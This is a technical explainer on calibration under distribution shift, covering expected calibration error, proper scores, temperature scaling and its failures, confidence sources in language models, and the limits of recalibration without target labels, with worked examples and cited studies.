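# Recalibrating classifiers and language models under distribution shift with little target data

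## What calibration is, and the ways data can shift

Calibration is agreement between a model's predicted probabilities and how often the predicted events occur. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. Checking this requires many forecasts, because a single one can't show whether the forecaster is calibrated. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by predicted probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, a rate of 53%, so the forecasts in that range were a little too low.

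Classifiers (programs that sort inputs into classes) and language models produce probabilities with their outputs, and users rely on these probabilities to decide which outputs to accept and which to pass to a person. The raw probabilities are often wrong, so engineers fit a correction on labelled examples, a step called recalibration. These examples come from the source distribution, and the model then runs on data from the target distribution. Recalibration is difficult when the two distributions differ and few target labels are available.

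### One score, the top label and the whole vector

In the binary case a model $f$ gives each input $x$ a probability $f(x)$ that its label $Y$ is 1. The model is calibrated if, for every value $s$,

$$P(Y=1 \mid f(X)=s)=s.$$

Of the emails that a calibrated spam filter scores at 0.7, 70% are spam.

With more than two classes, calibration has a weaker and a stronger definition. The weaker one, top-label calibration, concerns only the class the model rates most probable and the probability it gives that class, called the confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrated it with 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be right. The stronger one, full calibration, requires that among all inputs given the probability vector $q$, a fraction $q_k$ belong to class $k$, for every $k$. A model that outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) where the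 true frequencies are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) meets the top-label condition but not the full one. Full calibration is hard to test because few inputs receive the same vector. According to *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021), it becomes infeasible to achieve or verify with as few as four or five classes.

For a language model that answers questions, researchers usually set $Y=1$ when the answer is right and $Y=0$ when it is wrong. That makes the problem binary again, however many answers are possible.

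Each of these definitions contains a probability taken over some population of inputs, so, as *Privacy Preserving Recalibration under Domain Shift* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) points out, a classifier can be calibrated with respect to one distribution and not another. Suppose a model answers history and arithmetic questions, always with confidence 0.8, and gets 95% of the history and 65% of the arithmetic right. On a source with equal numbers of each, it is right 80% of the time and perfectly calibrated. On a target with nine arithmetic questions for every history question, it is right 68% of the time (0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.95), so it is overconfident by 12 points. The model and the difficulty of each question are unchanged, but the model's underconfidence on history no longer cancels out its overconfidence on arithmetic, as it did on the source.

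### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts $n$ predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|.$$

Here is an invented case with 100 answers and three bins.

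| Confidence bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The ECE is 0.115. Over all 100 answers, the mean confidence is 0.785 and the accuracy is 0.69, a difference of 0.095. This difference is smaller than the ECE because the model is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two, so the errors partly cancel in the overall means. ECE avoids this cancellation by taking the absolute value of each bin's error before averaging.

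The absolute value also makes ECE unreliable on small samples. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers, all with confidence 0.8. Eight right answers would give a gap of zero, but the model will often get seven or nine right by chance, and the gap counts as positive in both cases. The average gap is about 0.10, even though the model has no calibration error. With 1,000 answers in the bin, it shrinks to about 0.01. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 predictions and 15 equal-width bins, and found that the measured ECE was systematically too large. The bias was most severe for perfectly calibrated models, which makes it harder to check whether recalibration has worked. Using bins that hold equal numbers of predictions reduces the bias, and the best number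 of bins grows with the sample size. When the paper compared recalibration methods on ten image classifiers, choosing by standard ECE gave the same method as a more careful estimate for only three of them, against seven for the paper's proposed estimator.

### Brier score and log loss

ECE has a second weakness, which more data does not fix. If a model is right 70% of the time, replacing every confidence with 0.7 brings the ECE to zero, but the confidences no longer help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues described such constant predictions as "perfectly calibrated but uninformative" in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019).

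Proper scores penalise this. A proper score is a loss that is lowest in expectation when the model states the true probability. The two common ones, for a stated probability $p$ and an outcome $y$ of 0 or 1, are

$$\text{Brier}=(p-y)^2,\qquad \text{log loss}=-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p).$$

With several classes, the Brier score sums the squared differences over the classes and log loss is minus the log of the probability given to the true class. (Some authors halve the multiclass Brier score or divide it by the number of classes, so values from different papers may not be comparable.) To see why the Brier score is proper, let the true probability be $q$. The expected score is

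$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $p=q$. The first term is the cost of miscalibration. The second measures how uncertain the outcome remains once the score is known, and it separates the constant model from a useful one. Always stating 0.7 gives a Brier score of 0.21. A calibrated model that states 0.95 on half the answers and 0.45 on the other half has the same accuracy and the same ECE of zero, but a Brier score of about 0.15.

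A correction that uses only the model's output cannot add information about the label, so it cannot reduce the remaining uncertainty. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) concluded in *CalArena* that any fall in a proper score after such a correction must come from better calibration, and they ranked methods by that fall instead of by ECE. They preferred the Brier score to log loss, which becomes infinite when a model assigns probability zero to an outcome that occurs.

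### The standard corrections

Most corrections act on logits. The logit of a probability $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at $p=0.5$ and runs to infinity in both directions. A neural classifier with $K$ classes computes one logit $z_k$ per class and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

With a single logit the counterpart is the sigmoid, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$.

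Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number $T$ before the logits are converted to probabilities. In the binary case, a logit of 2 gives a probability of 0.88; with $T=2$, the logit becomes 1 and the probability falls to 0.73. Values of $T$ above 1 soften the probabilities, and values below 1 sharpen them. The order of the classes doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. Platt scaling fits a slope and an intercept. The intercept can move all probabilities up or down together, which a temperature cannot do in the binary case. Isotonic regression doesn't assume a formula; it fits the non-decreasing step function of the score that is closest to the labels in squared error.

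| Correction | Corrected probability | Numbers fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | $\mathrm{softmax}(z/T)$ | 1 |
| Platt scaling | $\sigma(az+b)$ | 2 |
| Matrix scaling | $\mathrm{softmax}(Wz+b)$ | $K(K+1)$ |
| Isotonic regression | non-decreasing step function of the score | no fixed number; the data determine the steps |

Engineers normally choose $T$, or $a$ and $b$, to minimise log loss on held-out labelled data, without changing the model itself. More flexible methods can make calibration worse when labels are scarce. For a 110-layer network on a 100-class image task, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5% before correction, 1.3% after temperature scaling and 5.0% after isotonic regression. Matrix scaling, which fits 10,100 parameters, raised it to 25.5%. The number of parameters doesn't determine the result by itself, since a carefully regularised form of matrix scaling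 ranked first among multiclass methods in nearly 2,000 experiments by Berta and colleagues.

Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out and test data came from the same distribution. When Ovadia and colleagues corrupted the test images with blur, noise and similar distortions, the ECE of temperature-scaled models rose as the corruption became more severe.

### Where a language model's score comes from

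An image classifier has one obvious measure of confidence, but a language model has at least three, and a correction fitted to one of them does not transfer to another.

The first is token probability, the probability the model assigned to each token of its answer (a token is a word or piece of a word). Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took the geometric mean over the answer's tokens so that long answers wouldn't score lower just because of their length. This score depends heavily on the text that precedes the answer. Across five open models and four question sets, they kept each answer fixed and changed only that text, from the bare question to the prompt that had produced the answer. The mean token score rose from 0.149 to 0.732, turning underconfidence into overconfidence. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change also reversed which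 was better calibrated, token probability or the confidence the model stated in words. Some commercial services do not reveal token probabilities (*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, 2025).

Stated, or verbalised, confidence needs no such access, because the user asks the model for a number between 0 and 1 and reads it from the reply. To apply temperature or Platt scaling, the user converts this number to a logit. A stated 0 or 1 has an infinite logit, so Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, first clamped the number to between 0.000001 and 0.999999. They entered 0.5 for unreadable replies. Whether stated confidence is as well calibrated as token probability can depend on the population of questions. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability on a multiple-choice test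 in African languages, while in English the two were about equal.

The third source is agreement. The user asks the model the same question $K$ times and takes the share of samples that give the most common answer. Agreement measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples, 50 per question in each run, on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. On the science questions, OpenAI's gpt-4.1, a model from 2025, reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The lowest possible agreement also depends on the question format. With four options, even random guessing gives a share of about a quarter or more.

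### Covariate, label and conditional shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels can be factored as $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$ or $p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$, and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes them this way.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes from $p(x)$ to $q(x)$, while $p(y\mid x)$ stays fixed. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs and then applied to cartoons. The importance weight $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$ is how many times more likely an input is under the target than under the source. The change in the mixture of history and arithmetic questions was also a covariate shift, and it shows that calibration can fail even when $p(y\mid x)$ is fixed. Calibration is preserved if accuracy at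 each score stays the same, but many different inputs can share a score, so a change in their proportions can change that accuracy.

Label shift changes the class frequencies $p(y)$ but leaves $p(x\mid y)$, the distribution of inputs within each class, unchanged. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use the example of medical diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms. Suppose 80% of flu patients and 20% of other patients have a fever. When 10% of patients have flu, a patient with a fever has flu with probability 0.31. In an epidemic, when 30% have flu, that probability rises to 0.63. The correct probability for a given input changes, but Bayes' rule gives the new value once the new class frequencies are known. When the label is whether a language model's answer is right, the frequency of the "right" class is the model's accuracy.

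Conditional shift, also called concept shift, is a change in $p(y\mid x)$ that no such rule accounts for. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes a change in the threshold above which a case counts as positive. If a clinic lowers the blood pressure at which it diagnoses hypertension, some patients are relabeled from healthy to ill although their readings haven't changed, and the clinic's readings alone can't be used to detect the shift.

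### Four situations, and how to score a repair

An engineer's options for correcting a shift depend on what data is available from the target distribution. Sometimes there is none, as when a company releases a model to users it has never observed, and the correction has to rely on data from one or more source distributions. More often there are plenty of unlabelled inputs, which the engineer can use to measure how the inputs and the model's scores have changed, but not how often the model is right.

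A few labels help, but only to a limited extent. Luo and colleagues imagine hospitals that must each recalibrate a diagnostic model for a new strain of a virus after seeing only a handful of patients. With 16 labels, the standard error of an estimated accuracy can be as large as 12.5 percentage points. In the remaining case, labels arrive gradually and after a delay. For example, a bank learns whether a borrower repaid a loan months or years after the model scored it, and by then the applicants may have changed again.

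To compare repairs across these situations one needs a reference point. Oracle calibration is the correction that plentiful target labels would give, and it stands for the best attainable result. Zero error is the wrong benchmark, because a single temperature, for instance, may leave some miscalibration even when fitted on the target itself. With $E$ for calibration error on the target,

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{E_{\text{source-fitted}}-E_{\text{method}}}{E_{\text{source-fitted}}-E_{\text{oracle}}}.$$

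If the source-fitted correction leaves an error of 0.12, the oracle 0.02 and the method under test 0.05, the method has closed 70% of the gap between the source-fitted correction and the oracle. This share is negative when the method leaves more error than the source-fitted correction, and it is unstable when the source-fitted correction is already close to the oracle. Computing it requires many held-out target labels.

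Averages can hide failures, so the harm rate should be reported alongside the share recovered. The harm rate is the fraction of source-to-target transfers in which a correction worsens the target score. Afrin and Shihab computed it for eight language models that graded other models' answers, over 448 transfers between eight kinds of task. Platt scaling fitted on the source lowered the mean Brier score by 0.052 but made the score worse in 34% of the transfers.

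## Why a temperature fitted on old data fails on new data

The temperature $T$ that minimises log loss on the source data depends on how confident the model was there and how often it was right. A shift can change either, and the best temperature then changes too.

### How right and wrong predictions determine the temperature

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *PseudoCal*, split the log loss into a part from correct predictions and a part from wrong ones. In the binary case, let $m_i$ be the logit of the class the model predicts for input $i$, so that $m_i$ is positive and the confidence after scaling is $c_i=\sigma(m_i/T)$. The average loss over $N$ predictions is

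$$L(T)=\frac{1}{N}\Bigl[\sum_{\text{right}}\log\bigl(1+e^{-m_i/T}\bigr)+\sum_{\text{wrong}}\log\bigl(1+e^{m_i/T}\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The first sum shrinks as $T$ approaches zero, which moves every confidence towards 1. The second shrinks as $T$ grows, which moves every confidence towards 0.5. Correct predictions therefore pull the temperature down and wrong ones push it up. The two effects balance where the derivative is zero:

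$$\sum_i m_i c_i=\sum_{\text{right}} m_i.$$

At the fitted temperature, average confidence equals accuracy when both averages weight each prediction by its logit. Confident predictions have the largest weights, so a few confident errors can raise $T$ considerably. This condition is a single equation that constrains only the overall average, so confidence and accuracy can still differ at individual confidence levels.

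Suppose a model gives every prediction a logit of 4, which is a raw confidence of 0.98. All the weights are then equal, and the fitted confidence is simply the accuracy. If the model is right 90% of the time on the source,

$$T=\frac{4}{\mathrm{logit}(0.90)}=\frac{4}{2.197}\approx 1.82.$$

Of 100 source predictions, 90 are right and 10 are wrong. If the scaled logit rises slightly, the loss falls at a rate of $1-c=0.10$ on each right prediction and rises at a rate of $c=0.90$ on each wrong one. These effects cancel, since $90 \times 0.10 = 10 \times 0.90 = 9$, so no small change in $T$ lowers the total loss.

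If accuracy falls to 70% on the target while the logits stay at 4, the 70 right predictions contribute 7 and the 30 wrong ones contribute 27, so a higher temperature lowers the loss. The best temperature is $4/\mathrm{logit}(0.70)=4/0.847\approx 4.72$. The old temperature still gives a confidence of 0.90, which is 20 points too high.

| Temperature | Stated confidence | Target ECE | Target log loss |
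|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 0.98 | 0.28 | 1.22 |
| 1.82 (fitted on the source) | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 4.72 (fitted on the target) | 0.70 | 0 | 0.61 |

The old temperature is better than no correction here, but its log loss is higher than 0.69, the loss from always predicting a probability of 0.5. If accuracy on the target data fell below 50%, no positive temperature could lower the model's confidence enough to match it, because temperature scaling never takes a binary classifier's confidence in its predicted class below 0.5.

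A drop in accuracy does not always require a new temperature. If the target inputs were harder and the model's logits fell from 4 to 1.54, the old temperature would still give the correct confidence of 0.70. The best temperature depends on the ratio between the logits and the log-odds of being right. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) studies this ratio in networks that classify the nodes of a graph, and gives the best temperature as $1/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the effective slope between logits and true log-odds. Across many combinations of source and target, this formula predicted the oracle temperature with a correlation of 0.99 and a mean absolute error of 0.11. Using a separate correction for each node gave no protection, because the extra parameters were also fitted on source data and the errors went in the same direction.

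Calculating the right temperature for the target data requires the model's accuracy on that data, and measuring accuracy requires labels. Researchers who have those labels can fit the temperature again. For question answering, *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) refits the temperature for each model on every new dataset, and treats the step as a small version of adapting a pretrained model to a new task.

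### Corrupted images and scrambled advertising data

Ovadia and colleagues documented this failure on a large scale in 2019. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes, and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They fitted the temperature on uncorrupted images, then applied 16 types of corruption to the test images at five severities, for 80 test conditions per dataset.

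They compared temperature scaling with the raw probabilities and with several methods that average many predictions, including an ensemble and dropout. The ensemble had ten networks trained separately from different random starting points. Dropout switches off random parts of one network and averages the results over many runs. A third test used advertising data from Criteo, with 37 million records and a binary label. They created a shift in this data by replacing each categorical feature with a random value with a chosen probability.

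| Dataset | ECE over shifted test sets | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet | upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Criteo | median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| Criteo | upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

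The old temperature still reduced calibration error on images, but by a smaller percentage where the error was large. On CIFAR-10, it cut the median ECE by 61% and the upper quartile by only 38%. On ImageNet, the reductions were 29% and 21%.

Ensembles did better on both image datasets. A plausible reason is that separately trained networks disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, so their average is less confident on those inputs. A temperature gives two inputs with the same logits the same confidence, even if only one is unfamiliar. Doubling the number of filters in a single network improved neither accuracy nor calibration under medium or strong corruption, so size alone does not explain the advantage. Five networks were enough for most of the gain, but all five must be trained and run.

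On the Criteo data, temperature scaling performed worse than no correction. The median Brier score rose from 0.385 to 0.391 and the median log loss from 0.788 to 0.829. The paper does not report the fitted temperature, but a value below 1 could produce this result. Fitting gives such a value when the model is underconfident on the source data. This sharpens the model's probabilities, which adds to the error if the model is overconfident on the target data.

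Temperatures below 1 do occur in practice. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) tested two networks that detect a collapsed lung or fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. The temperatures fitted on the source dataset, CheXpert, were between 0.75 and 0.82. On X-rays from a different dataset, MIMIC-CXR, they did not consistently improve ECE, and confidence in wrong predictions rose. That rise would also have happened without a shift, because a temperature below 1 raises confidence in every binary prediction, right or wrong. It still matters to a doctor, and could go unnoticed if ECE fell.

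### Satellite images under cloud

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) shows that a temperature fitted on source data can do little when the model was already well calibrated. The study examined 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven on ordinary photographs, and one was a baseline of random filters. The researchers left the encoders unchanged and trained a linear classifier on top of each, for four satellite or aerial image datasets. They fitted the temperature once per classifier on 400 clean images, then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five severities.

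At the third level of cloud severity, mean accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.34. Temperature scaling raised average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for the encoders trained on satellite and aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those trained on ordinary photographs.

The clean results suggest why. Without cloud, average ECE was only 0.034 for the first group and 0.038 for the second, so fitting had little to correct and most temperatures were probably close to 1. Cloud made almost every model severely overconfident, which would have required a much higher temperature. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the old temperature already softened the probabilities, and overconfidence under corruption called for more softening.

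Although the averages changed little, the effect of temperature scaling differed between encoders. Scaling lowered ECE by 0.066 for one encoder and raised it by 0.069 for another. At this severity, it worsened the Brier score for 9 of the 16 encoders (56%).

Choosing the encoder with the best calibration on clean images would not have solved the problem, because the rank correlation between ECE on clean images and ECE under cloud was only 0.07 at the same severity. Ensembles helped somewhat, but these consisted of five linear classifiers on one shared encoder, so their predictions could vary less than those of fully separate networks. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a model that represents uncertainty about its own fitted function, roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but raised it from about 0.036 to 0.108 on clean images.

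The corruptions were synthetic, and Lehmann and colleagues did not retrain the encoders, so the exact figures may not hold for real cloud or fully retrained models.

### When calibration survives a shift

Calibration often fails after a shift in corruption tests, but these tests don't show that it must fail. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) derives the exact condition under which calibration holds after a covariate shift.

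Let $C$ be the event that a prediction is right and $S$ its confidence. Under covariate shift the probability of being right on a given input, $P(C\mid x)$, is the same in the source and the target. The model computes $S$ from $x$, so $S$ adds no information once $x$ is known. Accuracy at a given confidence is therefore an average over all the inputs that receive it:

$$P(C\mid S=s)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(C\mid X)\mid S=s\bigr].$$

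Only the mixture of inputs inside this average can differ between the two distributions. Accuracy at each confidence level stays the same if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\bigl[P(C\mid X)\mid S=s\bigr]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\bigl[P(C\mid X)\mid S=s\bigr]\quad\text{for every } s.$$

This is the expectation consistency condition. If it holds, a model that is calibrated on the source is also calibrated on the target.

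The model that answered history and arithmetic questions with confidence 0.8 violated the condition, because its average correctness at that confidence was 0.80 on the source and 0.68 on the target. If the target had instead only replaced the source's history questions with geography questions, and the model had answered these with the same confidence and the same 95% accuracy, average correctness would still be 0.80 even though half the inputs were new. The condition is therefore much weaker than requiring the two input distributions to match.

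Dong and colleagues give a symmetric example in which the shift does no damage at all. The input is a single number $x$, drawn from a normal distribution centred at $-0.5$ on the source and $+0.5$ on the target, with variance 1 in both. The model's probability for the first class is $1-x^2/4$, while the true probability is $1-|x|/2$. (These formulas apply for $x$ between $-2$ and 2.)

A stated probability of 0.75 can come only from $x=-1$ or $x=1$, and the true probability is 0.5 at both points. The shift makes $x=1$ more common and $x=-1$ rarer, but the average true probability over the two points is still 0.5. The same argument works for every other stated probability. The model is therefore miscalibrated by the same amount on the source and the target, so a correction that turned 0.75 into 0.5 would remain valid after the shift.

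Real shifts are rarely so mild. Dong and colleagues calibrated models on some image domains and tested them on another. ECE rose from 1.5% to 55.8% when they moved from ordinary ImageNet photographs to sketches of the same classes, and from 3.8% to 22.3% when they moved from paintings, cartoons and sketches to photographs.

Their tests on handwritten and photographed digits also compare temperature scaling with a reference calibrated on target labels:

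| Network and target | No correction | Source-fitted temperature | Reference with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 27.3% | 27.7% | 0.3% |
| DenseNet40, postal digits (USPS) | 15.7% | 13.1% | 2.5% |
| DenseNet40, house numbers (SVHN) | 80.8% | 77.2% | 0.9% |

The figures are ECE. The last column shows that calibration was possible on these targets, but not what a temperature fitted on target data would achieve alone, because the reference used a different calibration method, with a loss built on a smoothed version of ECE.

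To check the condition directly, an engineer would need the average correctness of target predictions at each confidence level, which can't be measured without target labels. Dong and colleagues estimate it with an extra classifier and build a training loss from the estimates. Their derivation also assumes covariate shift. Under conditional shift, matching the averages of the old probabilities no longer guarantees calibration.

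### When one temperature is not enough even without a shift

In the symmetric example, a correction fitted on the source would transfer perfectly, but no single temperature can produce that correction. A stated probability of 0.75 should become 0.5, which requires an infinite $T$, while 0.96 should become 0.80, which requires a $T$ of about 2.3. No positive temperature can change 0.51 to the correct 0.30, because temperature scaling cannot move a probability from one side of 0.5 to the other.

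A temperature fitted on mixed data can also leave a model overconfident on some of the data and underconfident on other parts. In *Chinese Decision* (2026), a single temperature left a language model overconfident by 1.4 points in its general answers but underconfident by 1.1 points in its medical answers and 2.0 points in its financial answers.

*On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) proves that the problem can be severe when classes overlap. In the paper's simplest case, each class occupies an interval on a line, and the intervals overlap in pairs. An input in an overlap belongs to each of two classes with probability 0.5. But a network that fits every training label will be very confident near each training point in that point's label. Its second-highest logit barely indicates that one other class is plausible and the rest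 are impossible.

With ten classes, the correct output where two classes overlap is 0.5 for each of those two and zero for the other eight. If the network gives one of the two a high logit and the other nine classes the same low logit, a temperature that lowers the top class to 0.5 spreads the remaining 0.5 evenly over the other nine. The second plausible class then gets only 0.056, while the eight impossible classes get 0.44 between them. The same temperature also lowers confidence outside the overlap, where high confidence was justified.

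Their theorem covers networks that fit every training label by a wide margin and whose logits change little close to the training points. Even if an engineer could choose $T$ with full knowledge of the true distribution, the remaining error would be at least of order

$$\Bigl(1-\alpha-\frac{1}{k}\Bigr)\log k,$$

where $k$ is the number of classes and $1-\alpha$ is the share of each class that lies in the overlap. For a fixed overlap and many classes, the result is asymptotically no better than guessing at random. The error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones on each input. This is a stricter test than calibration, so a model could fail it and still have accurate top-label confidence on average.

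The experiments are less convincing than the proof. Chidambaram and Ge report that, on two 300-dimensional Gaussian classes, log loss after temperature scaling rose from 0.26 when the classes were well separated to 4.30 when they were almost identical, and ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.47. But a very large temperature gives each class a probability of 0.5 and a log loss of 0.69, so the fitted temperature was far from the best one, and the experiment exaggerates the limits of temperature scaling. Mixup, which trains a network on blends of examples and their labels, had a log loss of 0.82 on the same data. They also prove that, for at least some of the distributions on which temperature scaling fails, a version of Mixup has an error bound that does not depend on the amount of overlap.

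Overlap also occurs when people disagree about the right label. If 60 of 100 annotators choose one answer, a dataset that stores only the majority vote records that answer as certain. A model that predicts it with high confidence is then scored as correct, which lowers the fitted temperature. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, compared temperatures fitted on these single labels with temperatures fitted on the full distribution of human answers. Fitting on the full distribution gave a higher temperature in all nine combinations of model and dataset. For images, it was about 1.3 times as high, and the Brier scores against the human distribution differed by only 0.002 to 0.003. For judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, it was about 2.2 to 3.5 times as high, and the Brier scores differed by 0.045 to 0.134.

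Some of the larger language gap may instead come from a shift between the sentence pairs used to fit the first temperature and those used in the test. The test pairs came from a collection of highly ambiguous cases, and the fitting pairs may have been more ordinary. Dogah also notes that on half of the language tests the models were right only 50% to 53% of the time with three possible answers, which makes their confidence hard to interpret.

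## What cannot be known without target labels

No recalibration method can guarantee calibration from unlabelled target data without an assumption about the shift. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two targets that cannot be told apart without labels.

### Two targets that look the same

Suppose every target input is the same and receives the same score. In target A its label is 1 with probability 1/4, and in target B with probability 3/4. The unlabelled target data is identical in both cases, however many inputs are collected, and so is the labelled source data. Any procedure must therefore return the same probability $q$ for both targets. Its calibration errors are $|q-\tfrac14|$ and $|q-\tfrac34|$, which add up to at least 1/2, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more. Choosing $q=\tfrac12$ gives an error of exactly 1/4 on both. With label rates of 0 and 1 instead, the same argument gives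 an error of at least 1/2 on one of the targets.

Ordinary data can be ambiguous in the same way as this artificial example. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that we can determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy from labelled source data and unlabelled target data only if an additional assumption leaves a single possible $p(y\mid x)$ for the target. Covariate shift and label shift are two such assumptions, and they can give different accuracy estimates from the same data.

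In the flu example, 26% of all patients have a fever when 10% have flu. Suppose a clinic finds that the share with a fever has risen to 38%. Under label shift, flu must have risen to 30% of patients, and a patient with a fever now has flu with probability 0.63. Under covariate shift, fevers have become more common, but the probability that a patient with a fever has flu is still 0.31. The clinic's temperature readings fit both explanations equally well.

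A similar result holds for prediction sets, which are lists of plausible labels meant to include the true one with a chosen probability. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that even unlimited unlabelled inputs cannot in general determine the smallest sets that achieve this for every class. Listing every label at least ensures that a prediction set includes the true one, but calibration has no such fallback, since even the answer of 1/2 was wrong on both targets above.

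Recalibration methods get around the impossibility either by assuming something that rules out one of the two targets or by collecting labels.

| Method | What has to be true of the target |
|---|---|
| Reweighting source data | $p(y\mid x)$ is unchanged, and the source covers every kind of target input |
| Correcting for class frequencies | $p(x\mid y)$ is unchanged, and there are no new classes |
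| Building a substitute labelled set | The model's errors on the substitute resemble its errors on the target |
| Using a second model, or agreement between repeated answers | The second model or the agreement is a reliable guide to correctness |
| Calibrating across known domains | The target resembles the known domains |
| Multicalibration | $p(y\mid x)$ is unchanged, and the groups can describe how the inputs changed |
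| Fitting on a few target labels | The labelled examples are representative |
| Updating as outcomes arrive | Outcomes arrive soon enough to correct later predictions |

For instance, if the source contained the repeated input with a label rate of 1/4, the first assumption would rule out target B. The second assumption is strong enough that *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) uses it to estimate the calibration error from unlabelled target inputs.

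### The accuracy gap as a warning sign

Researchers often judge whether an old correction still works by comparing the model's accuracy on the source and the target, but measuring this accuracy gap requires some target labels. Afrin and Shihab use the gap to derive a lower bound on calibration error.

Let $\pi_s$ and $\pi_t$ be the accuracies on the source and the target, and $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ the mean scores after correction. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the overall means, so the difference between the means is never larger than the calibration error:

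$$\mathrm{CE}_t\ge|\pi_t-\mu_t|.$$

Getting from $\pi_t$ to $\mu_t$ by way of the source gives

$$\mathrm{CE}_t\ge|\pi_t-\pi_s|-|\mu_t-\mu_s|-|\pi_s-\mu_s|.$$

The first term is the accuracy gap, the second is the change in the mean score, and the third is the correction's average error on the source. In the earlier example, a classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% while its confidence stays at 0.90. The bound is 0.20, which equals its actual calibration error. When its confidence also falls to 0.70, the accuracy gap is still 0.20, but the bound is zero and the classifier is calibrated.

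An accuracy gap of zero does not guarantee that a model is calibrated on the target either. Suppose a model gives half its answers a score of 1/4 and half a score of 3/4, and is calibrated on the source, so that half of all its answers are right. One target is identical to the source. On a second target, answers scored 1/4 are right three-quarters of the time, and answers scored 3/4 are right one-quarter of the time. Half of the answers are right on both targets, so the accuracy gap is zero on both, but the calibration error is 0 on the first and 1/2 on the second.

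### An audit of language-model judges

Afrin and Shihab tested the accuracy gap on judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. They used eight domains with 40 questions each: school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge, three kinds of question answering, summarisation, programming, and questions that invite common misconceptions. A correction fitted on one domain and tested on another counts as one transfer, so each judge provides 8 × 7 = 56 transfers for each set of answers.

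| Judges | Model that wrote the answers | Transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 open models, 1.1 to 7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 448 |
| 4 open models, 7 to 9 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 224 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56 |
| The first 8 judges again | Llama-3.2-1B | 448 |

In total, there were 13 judges and 1,176 transfers. Each judge was given the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and was asked to rate the model's answer for correctness with a single number from 0 to 1. This measure of confidence was fragile. One judge's replies were unreadable in 21% of cases, and rewording the prompt without changing its meaning moved the overall failure rate between 2% and 11%.

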